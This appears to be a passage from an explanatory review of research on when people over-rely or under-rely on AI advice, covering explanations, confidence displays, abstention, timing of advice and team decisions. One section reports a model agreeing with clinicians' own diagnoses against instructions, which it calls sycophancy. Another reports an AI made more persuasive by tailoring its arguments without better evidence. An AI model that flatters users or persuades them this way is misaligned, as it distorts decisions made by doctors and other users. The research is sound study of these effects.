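Other evidence on AI literacy is no more encouraging. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) asked 50 computing students to solve 14 programming problems with suggestions from an AI assistant, six of them deliberately wrong. Students first rated their own understanding of AI, including its risks and how to prompt it. These ratings predicted neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. Even physicians trained to use language models did worse when the advice contained planted errors, so users who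 know that an AI can be wrong may still not recognize which answers are wrong.

### Thinking style

*Need for cognition* is a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves. Studies that Pitts and colleagues review found that people who score highly are less likely to follow wrong AI recommendations, perhaps because they find checking less tedious.

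The programming experiment only partly supports this. Students with a greater need for cognition relied on the assistant more appropriately overall (a correlation of 0.37) and rejected less of its good advice (−0.31). But the trait did not significantly predict how often they followed bad advice. The questionnaire also asked whether students enjoyed programming problems, so it may partly have measured skill. Students' ratings of their own programming knowledge had the same correlation with appropriate reliance.

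Pitts and colleagues found that none of the traits they measured before the task, including general trust in AI, predicted over-reliance. Trust in the assistant after the task did predict it (0.44), but that trust may have resulted from over-reliance, since students who had missed the assistant's mistakes had no reason to stop trusting it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies in which people more inclined to trust technology relied more on correct advice.

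These failures may also have occurred because six wrong suggestions are too few to measure a person's tendency to over-rely. A student who would follow half of all wrong suggestions in the long run has about a one in three chance of following two or fewer out of six, and the same chance of following four or more. With that much random variation in the scores, a study of 50 students could easily miss a real link.

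Thinking style may matter more for how an organisation introduces a tool. In a field experiment with the sales force of a multinational drug company, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) adapted working procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives so that salespeople could use an AI tool in a way that suited their *cognitive style*, meaning how they prefer to take in information and solve problems. Salespeople performed better with this tailoring. Without it, the AI could leave them worse off than before, and the researchers' qualitative evidence points to conflicting roles, confusion about responsibilities and lack of use.

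This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the working arrangements and measured performance in a real job. But they changed four things at once, so a company could not tell from the result whether training alone, for example, would have been enough.

### From online volunteers to professionals

Most evidence on appropriate reliance comes from novices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and the other two used people with relevant expertise or experience of AI. Traits that matter in these samples may matter less at work. For example, less able participants gained more from AI in Caplin and colleagues' photograph task, but less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more in Yu and colleagues' study.

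One likely reason is that professionals differ less in ability, because training and selection have removed most of the variation that made ability a useful predictor online. Suppose every 10 points of lower accuracy adds 3 points to the gain from a tool. If online participants range from 50% to 90% accurate, their expected gains differ by up to 12 points. Among professionals who range from 80% to 90%, the difference is at most 3 points, which a study could easily miss.

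Professionals also have other evidence to use. A radiologist can look at the scan again, read the patient's history and recall similar cases. Someone guessing a stranger's age from a photograph has little to go on besides a general feeling about the AI and about themselves, so personality may strongly affect whether they follow the advice. Doctors also have more reason to check the advice, because skipping a check may harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit, while an online participant risks only a small bonus. Need for cognition may therefore matter most where checking is optional, and less where a hospital's procedures require it.

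How readily people accept AI advice can also vary by country. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) found that Indian participants accepted more of an AI's writing suggestions than Americans did. Since the essays had no right answers, this does not show that either group relied on the AI too much.

Because background predicts so little, Yu and colleagues suggest testing how each radiologist responds to the tool on realistic cases before deciding whether to provide it. This would measure the benefit directly but take many cases. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a test of 200 scans contains only about ten of its mistakes, which is too few to show whether a radiologist who catches most of them is careful or just lucky.

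## How do explanations, stated confidence and the timing of advice change decisions?

An explanation helps people use advice well when it makes the answer easier to check. Otherwise it mostly makes the advice more convincing, whether the advice is right or wrong. Stated confidence is useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Advice can have more influence when people see it before they form their own view, which helps only if the advice is usually better than their own judgement.

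### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad advice. If a program calls a review positive for reasons that make no sense, the reader should become suspicious. In many early experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them spot bad advice. In one experiment on fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

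Bansal and colleagues ran a fairer test, with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and for the logic questions it was a written argument.

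People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly increase this advantage. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a meta-analysis, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similarly small average effect of explanations, 0.07 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.30).

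Highlighting can mislead by drawing attention to only some of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer praises a beer's smell in the first sentence and calls it undrinkable in the last. If the AI misclassifies the review as positive, it will highlight the praise, and a reader in a hurry may stop there. In a pilot study, explanations misled people less when they also highlighted, in another colour, the words that pointed to the opposite answer. A later version highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low, but it did not significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

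### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort, and that the explanations in earlier experiments saved them little effort. Reading an AI's argument about a passage takes roughly as much effort as reading the passage itself, and checking an AI's list of the calories in each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

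In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation could save more work, people who were given one accepted fewer wrong answers than those who were not. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to understand and when a right answer earned more money.

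In the earlier example, the benefits clerk needed 5 minutes to check a recommendation, so checking saved time only if the tool was wrong more than about 4.5% of the time. If the tool also pointed to the line on the payslip that led to its recommendation, and this cut the check to 1 minute, checking would save time once the tool was wrong more than about 2.8% of the time.

The results of both research teams fit the idea that an explanation helps when it lets the user verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch. It doesn't need to describe how the AI reached the answer. For example, anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it leads to the exit, however the AI found it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an explanation of a model's reasoning can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model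 made its decision.

This condition also limits how much explanations can help people judge predictions. At most, an explanation can show a judge that the tool used a wrong fact, such as someone else's conviction. The judge still can't use it to verify that the defendant will return to court.

### Three formats for a diagnosis

A radiologist can compare a language model's reasoning with the scan, so a more detailed explanation might make the model's advice easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each (2,020 assessments), and each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

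| | Diagnosis with little or no explanation | List of five diagnoses, with reasons | One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a sound explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
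| Followed a right diagnosis with a flawed explanation | 81% | 75% | 94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a sound explanation | 25% | 63% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a flawed explanation | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step format clearly improved accuracy. The table gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. They also received more correct advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses slightly more accurate.

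The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did best. When they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group did not do significantly better, and radiologists with the list scored slightly higher (96% against 94%). GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

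The list seems to have made wrong advice much harder to resist. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so the doctor stops thinking of others. This may be why showing alternatives helped with the beer reviews but not with the diagnoses. A review can only be positive or negative, so highlighting both sides covers every possible answer, while a patient's illness may be missing from a list of five.

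However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the diagnosis alone and four with step-by-step reasoning. These were not all the same cases, so harder scans could explain some of the difference. The figures also count every match with the model's diagnosis, including mistakes the radiologist would have made without it.

### What a stated probability adds

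A tool's stated confidence, like a person's, is most useful if it is well calibrated and also varies between cases. Suppose a tool answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its user, working alone, would be right 75% of the time, whether the tool's stated confidence is high or low.

| Confidence the tool displays | Sensible response | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for 500 questions and 65% for the rest, both accurate | Follow the tool at 95% and keep one's own answer at 65% | 850 |
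| 80% for every question | Always follow the tool | 800 |
| 95% for every question | Always follow the tool | 800 |

The tool that always displays 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and the one that always displays 95% is overconfident. Both show the same confidence for every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. Users can outperform only the tool whose confidence varies from answer to answer.

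Bansal and colleagues' participants achieved synergy when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. But in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists did not benefit on average from seeing the AI's probabilities, because they gave them too little weight and overlooked that the AI had read the same image. Even when the AI's confidence is well calibrated, users still have to work out how much it adds to what they already know.

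Language models usually answer in prose, which can sound equally sure whether the answer is right or wrong. Mistakes in step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists less likely to follow a right diagnosis, while mistakes in the other two explanation formats made them 9 to 13 points less likely to do so. This suggests that orderly reasoning may discourage checking, although some of the radiologists may have recognised the right diagnosis for themselves.

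Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", can reduce over-reliance on AI when people look up information (cited in Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*).

### When the system declines to answer

A system can also withhold an answer that is unlikely to be right, but Wolczynski and colleagues point out that developers mostly optimise AI systems to respond every time.

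How often a system guesses affects how many wrong answers its users get. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions. If one guesses wrongly on 60% of the remaining 300 and the other on 5%, the first gives its users 180 wrong answers and the second gives them 15.

When an AI sometimes declines to give advice, this can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. Some participants received no advice on two of the decisions. The researchers had told them that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful, but picked the two decisions at random. The other participants always received advice.

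The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. They also asked them to rate how mentally demanding the advice had been, from 1 to 5.

| | Rated their own financial skills highly | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 115 | 340 |
| Accepted advice from the AI that always advised | 38.2% | 73.4% |
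| Accepted advice from the AI that sometimes declined | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden with the AI that always advised | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Mental burden with the AI that sometimes declined | 2.14 | 2.81 |

People who thought they were skilled accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes withheld it. Acceptance fell slightly among everyone else, though this could be due to chance. The accuracy of people's first answers, unlike their belief in their own skill, did not predict how they responded when the AI withheld advice.

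Withholding advice some of the time seems to have kept confident users from losing interest in it. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes declined to give advice accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing each recommendation against one's own view is tiring, and that confident users get a rest when the AI stays silent. The burden ratings fit this account, but in their analysis the lower burden explains only about 2 of the 15 points. The two versions also differed because the AI that always advised would, on two occasions, recommend an alternative regardless of the participant's choice, even if that choice was already good. Participants may have found this unhelpful, although those who experienced more disagreement did not accept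 less advice later.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not make anyone's decision worse. The experiment therefore does not show whether an AI that sometimes declines would also make confident users more willing to accept bad advice.

### Advice before or after the first judgement

Doctors may anchor on an AI's diagnosis if they see it first, or be reluctant to give up their own if they commit to it first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American clinicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases from Goh and colleagues' trial, using a customised version of GPT-4.

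In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians could see the model's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 clinicians first answered using their usual reference sources, then gave their answers to the model. The model responded with its own analysis and a comparison of the two, and the clinicians could then revise their answers.

Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6 points). The AI-second group's unaided answers had scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16).

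The model averaged 87% on its own, so anchoring on it would usually have helped clinicians, who scored 75% unaided. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about the harm that seeing the AI first could do when the model is wrong. Even when clinicians saw the AI's advice second, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of the 146 cases, though they rose in 52. Asking for the clinician's answer first also gives a hospital the record it needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

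Online shops face a similar choice about whether to place an AI summary of customer reviews above or below the reviews themselves. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants saw each product's description first, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product at each step.

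The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 points when they read it after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. The summary's smaller effect after the reviews is partly sensible, because someone who has read the reviews already knows much of what a summary could tell them.

People also underestimated the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their ratings more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. The experiment measured influence, not accuracy, because the ratings had no right answer. It may exaggerate the effect of real summaries, because the researchers made each one strongly positive or strongly negative.

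### Making people stop and think

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the features also made people less likely to accept correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction might reject the one that worked best.

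People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, gained the most. Someone who dislikes the effort can wait for the explanation without thinking about the case. A delay slows people who accept advice unchecked, but it does not make the advice easier to check.

Users' effort to verify AI advice seems to matter more than explanations of it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to reduce automation bias, while more effort to verify advice reduces complacency. They also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

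A gentler approach is to show people which advice most needs checking. General training may not be enough, since physicians trained to use language models still scored lower when the advice contained planted errors. One possible design uses several other AI models to produce a traffic-light signal, so that a warning about a doubtful recommendation does not depend only on the model that made it.

An invented example shows why using several models helps. Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Three other models each flag 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, and the light turns red if at least two flag the same recommendation.

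| | The three models make unrelated mistakes | The three models make identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations marked red | 179 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Right recommendations marked red | 22 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 89% | 67% |

If the three models always make the same mistakes, they are no better than one. Real models probably share some mistakes but not all. The image-recognition networks that Steyvers and colleagues studied agreed with each other more than they agreed with people.

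Warning signs in an AI's advice help only if people respond to them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications as well as its overall advice. By design, the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw the assessments agree, but seeing them disagree did not change their decisions.

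A traffic-light display of confidence could have the same weakness if people trust the advice more at green without being more careful at red. Before introducing one, a hospital would need to know how often the advice is right at each colour and whether doctors check more at red.

### Conversation, personal details and agreement

In a conversation, the user can challenge an answer. One clinician in Everett and colleagues' trial noticed that the model's answer included a fever that was not in the case description. The model accepted the correction, since the patient's temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C). Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that conversation can lead to more appropriate reliance than a fixed explanation, and other evidence that it can increase over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

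An experiment with stock rankings shows that an AI can become more persuasive without offering better evidence. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and the AI used the same facts about the companies in every version. Fitting the arguments to the participant's circumstances and values still roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

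Participants noticed the AI had tailored its arguments and said it had influenced them more, so telling people that advice is personalised may not be enough to protect them from its influence. An exploratory analysis suggests that less experienced investors were easier to persuade. However, several rankings were defensible, so participants who changed their minds did not necessarily make a worse choice.

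A chatbot may also adapt its answer to what the user already thinks. Everett and colleagues checked how often the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. This happened in 3% of cases when the model answered first and in 48% when it was given the clinician's answers beforehand, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. They connect the result with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Training on human ratings can encourage sycophancy because people tend to rate agreement highly.

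Nearly all the clinicians said that seeing the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. How much their confidence should have risen depends on whether the model had seen their answers. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis, and a model that has not seen it would agree 90% of the time if she is right and 30% if she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her confidence to 82%. A model that has seen her diagnosis might agree 95% of the time if she is right and 85% if she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 63%, even though its reply could be identical. To get two independent opinions, a hospital could have the doctor record her diagnosis where the model cannot see it before comparing it with the model's.

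## Does it help to have more people, or more AI advisers, on the team?

Extra people or AI advisers help most when each judges the case separately and they make different mistakes. Having several people use the same tool has improved accuracy little or not at all, because they all see the same advice and can leave the checking to one another.

### Several people, one tool

In *Automation bias and errors*, the flight simulation study in which training reduced students' errors, Skitka and colleagues (2000) also tested whether a second person helps. They compared 48 students flying alone with 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

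On average, crews and individuals missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between the two groups in either kind of error. With so few crews, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half an error, but it rules out a large benefit from working in a crew.

A second person should catch some of what the first one misses. Suppose a clerk working alone catches 60% of a tool's mistakes. Two clerks who were each that careful would catch 84%, if their lapses were unrelated. But if each relied on the other to check and caught only 37%, together they would catch 60%, the same as one careful clerk. Psychologists call this drop in effort *social loafing*. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as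 many errors as those working alone. The crews' results fit this explanation, although the multiplication problems may also have distracted the co-pilots.

Groups that discuss a case can follow the tool more than individuals do. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some American courts have used. Ninety-three participants decided alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

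| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the tool's | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected the tool's prediction when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Accepted the tool's prediction when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Final answer was right | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy for white defendants minus accuracy for Black defendants | 14 points | 1.8 points |

The groups accepted more of the tool's predictions, both correct and incorrect, so their accuracy was not significantly higher. The tool was right for only 57% of the defendants used in the experiment, so following it more could not have helped much. Following a better tool more often might have raised accuracy. The groups' decisions were fairer in one respect, with about equal accuracy for Black and white defendants.

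Based on the chat logs, the tool seems to have gained influence during group discussion. Some groups opened with its prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. When members could not agree, a group sometimes let the tool decide, so its prediction counted again after it had already influenced their votes. Groups whose members had approached earlier cases differently followed the tool less, but they were no more accurate.

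One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group is inclined to do. A person in this role may sound insincere and lose standing in the group (*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, 2025), so researchers have tried giving the role to a language model. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, found some evidence that groups relied on an AI's recommendation more appropriately when a language model argued against it. The 2025 study measured how safe, free to speak and satisfied members of groups with unequal power felt, rather than whether they decided correctly. A critic that always objects will also object to good advice, so the group still has to judge which objections are sound.

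### Separate votes and shared mistakes

People can also judge a case separately and then vote. How much a vote helps depends on how their mistakes overlap. Suppose three people each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each gets 700 right, and the majority answer counts.

| How the three people's mistakes overlap | Right answers by majority vote |
|---|---|
| No two people are ever wrong on the same question | 1,000 |
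| Their mistakes are unrelated | 784 |
| All three are always wrong on the same questions | 700 |
| Whenever anyone is wrong, exactly two of them are | 550 |

In the third row, the extra voters don't improve the result. In the last row, each pair of voters shares 150 mistakes, so the majority is wrong 450 times, more often than any single voter. If voters talk or see the same advice before voting, mistakes that would have been unrelated can become shared.

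Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a way to keep the judgements separate. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. If mistakes are unrelated and both people are equally accurate, the method's accuracy is:

$$p_H\,p_A + p_H^2\,(1-p_A) + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

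Here $p_H$ is a person's accuracy and $p_A$ is the AI's. The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The other two terms cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person reviews only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

Berger and colleagues simulated this method with more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, including ones on skin lesions, fake hotel reviews and predictions of rearrest. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The table applies their average rates to 1,000 cases, about 340 of which produced a disagreement.

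| | Cases | Right when one person sees the AI's advice | Right when a second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| All disagreements | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who had already answered rarely switched to the AI's answer when it was right. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the AI's right answer about twice as often. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, but these were less common than its right ones.

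Copying the AI in every disagreement would also have got 210 right. On these averages, the method recovers what people lose by refusing good advice but does not beat the AI alone, though it did in some of the datasets. The rates in the table imply that people were right about 69% of the time and the AI 77%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the formula would give about 81%, but the method got only about 77% because some mistakes were shared. The second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong, probably because some cases are hard for everyone.

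The comparison also favours the new method because it uses two people and the ordinary arrangement uses one. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could keep its best diagnosticians for this role. For people in the least accurate third, the method beat AI advice by 17 points when someone from the top third settled the disagreements, but was 1 point worse when another weak performer did. The method helps little when nobody is good at the task. With the hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than guessing, some versions of AI advice with an explanation beat the vote.

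### Physicians and language models

Pooling answers can help more with written diagnoses than with yes-or-no questions, because there are many ways to be wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

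The physicians and models had no access to one another's answers. Software matched different names for the same disease, then added up each diagnosis's points. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied each model's points by a weight based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and gave all physicians the same weight.

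If three equally weighted diagnosticians each rank a different wrong disease first and the right one second, this scoring gives each wrong disease 1 point and the right one 1.5. The group therefore picks the right disease, although none of its members ranked it first. If two of them had ranked the same wrong disease first, that disease would have won with 2 points.

Pairing a physician with any of the five models gave better diagnoses than either alone, even though four of the models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. All five models combined did better than 85% of the physicians, and adding a physician to that combination improved it further.

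Each model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, usually in first place, and groups of five physicians named it 55% to 65% of the time. Other models supplied the missing diagnosis much less often, because the models' answers were more similar to each other than to physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong.

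Zöller and colleagues link this to differences between the models and physicians. The models were trained on vast amounts of text but can invent facts and lack common sense, while physicians have experience and a better sense of context. Models trained on much the same text are also likely to pick up the same mistakes, though the study did not test the causes.

The gain in a clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may have picked cases for their teaching value and left out very common and very rare problems. The models are also old, and the best ones gained least from adding a physician, so a physician may add less to a current model. The study tested the pooled lists but not what a doctor would do after reading one. A doctor who gives too little weight to one model's advice might do the same with the group's.

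### One person, several AI advisers

When a person consults several AIs before deciding, the person has to combine their advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 260 people recruited through a Japanese website. Each participant judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each case, they answered, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its predictions.

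People were right 64% of the time before the advice. In the income task, they were right 70.6% of the time after advice from one AI and 73.7% after advice from three. Accuracy was also higher with three AIs than with one in the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%), but the difference was not significant in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task, but each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from five.

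How the AIs' answers were split mattered more than how many AIs there were. The table shows how often people gave up their first answer when it differed from the AI's or from the majority's.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Five AIs, all agreeing | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

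Tsuchiya and Baba interpret people's response to unanimous panels as a sign of pressure to conform, which a single dissenter partly relieves. Much of that response could also be reasonable. If each AI were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, five that agreed would be right almost 99% of the time, and a four-to-one majority 93% of the time. A three-to-two majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as one AI, because the two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's. Yet people gave way to a three-to-two majority less often than to a single AI, and their accuracy did not improve in those cases. Some said that disagreement among the AIs confused them.

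In this experiment the AIs' mistakes were probably related, because all the models for a task were trained on the same 500 examples. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, but people often followed it even when it was wrong. In the income task with three AIs, people who started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when one AI disagreed with the wrong majority, but only 21% of the time when all three were wrong.

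There is little direct evidence of social pressure. Participants rated the pressure they felt at between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and those who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups. In a second study with 88 new participants, giving the AIs faces, names and a chatty style changed neither accuracy nor reliance. People seem to have treated agreement mainly as information, so it is important that the information is sound, but anyone can manufacture agreement by running many copies of one model.

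A second opinion can also make people more sceptical of AI advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation accepted the AI's wrong recommendations less often but also rejected its right ones more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. Letting people request a human second opinion worked better in some cases.

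### Teams that produce something

Field experiments on people working with AI, alone or in teams, have mostly measured the quality of what they produce rather than whether they make correct decisions. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. The participants proposed solutions to real product-development problems, and expert judges rated the proposals.

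| | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 higher |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 higher |

Working with a colleague improved the average proposal when people had no AI, but added almost nothing when they did. One reason may be that a colleague and AI both supplied expertise that a person lacked. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, while people with AI produced a balance of the two regardless of background. Pairs with AI were still the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, which matters to a company that will develop only its best ideas.

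In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had about 2,300 people make advertisements for a think tank, each paired with either another person or an AI agent. Pairs with an AI produced 60% more per human worker and wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, the two kinds of pair did about equally well overall.

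Combining people and AIs can also help a group search. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players saw the best guess so far, then tried to guess a hidden word, scoring points for how close each guess was in meaning. Groups of people and AIs did better than groups of only people or only AIs. Mixing different AI systems gave only part of this benefit.

In that game, a bad guess did no harm because the next player saw only the best guess. Product teams can likewise drop a weak idea and keep a good one, so an extra member who is often wrong can still be useful. But a judge or a doctor must settle on one answer without knowing which is best, so an extra adviser who is often wrong can lead them to the wrong one.

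## How does long use change the people who decide?

People who work with a tool for months may learn when to rely on it, but they may also get worse at working without it or start making its mistakes themselves. Most experiments last about an hour, which is too short to show any of this. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, a physician who works through six cases has a 53% chance of seeing no mistakes. In that case, the experiment mostly measures what the physician already believed about such tools.

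Workplace records cover longer periods, but they show different trends. Radiologists using a tool for finding blood clots rejected fewer of its findings by the second year, while Virginia's judges seem to have used risk scores less over time.

### Learning when to trust a tool

First impressions of an AI tool can last. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw an AI fail at the start became less inclined to follow its advice. But a mistake in the first case is no stronger evidence against a tool than a mistake in the fiftieth, provided the tool's accuracy stays the same and the user sees every result.

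First impressions of a tool may last partly because they lead users to stop collecting the evidence that would correct them. A radiologist who finds that a tool's first ten suggestions are correct may stop checking and miss the error in the eleventh. A manager may stop opening a forecasting tool after its first forecast is badly wrong, and never find out that the next twenty were good.

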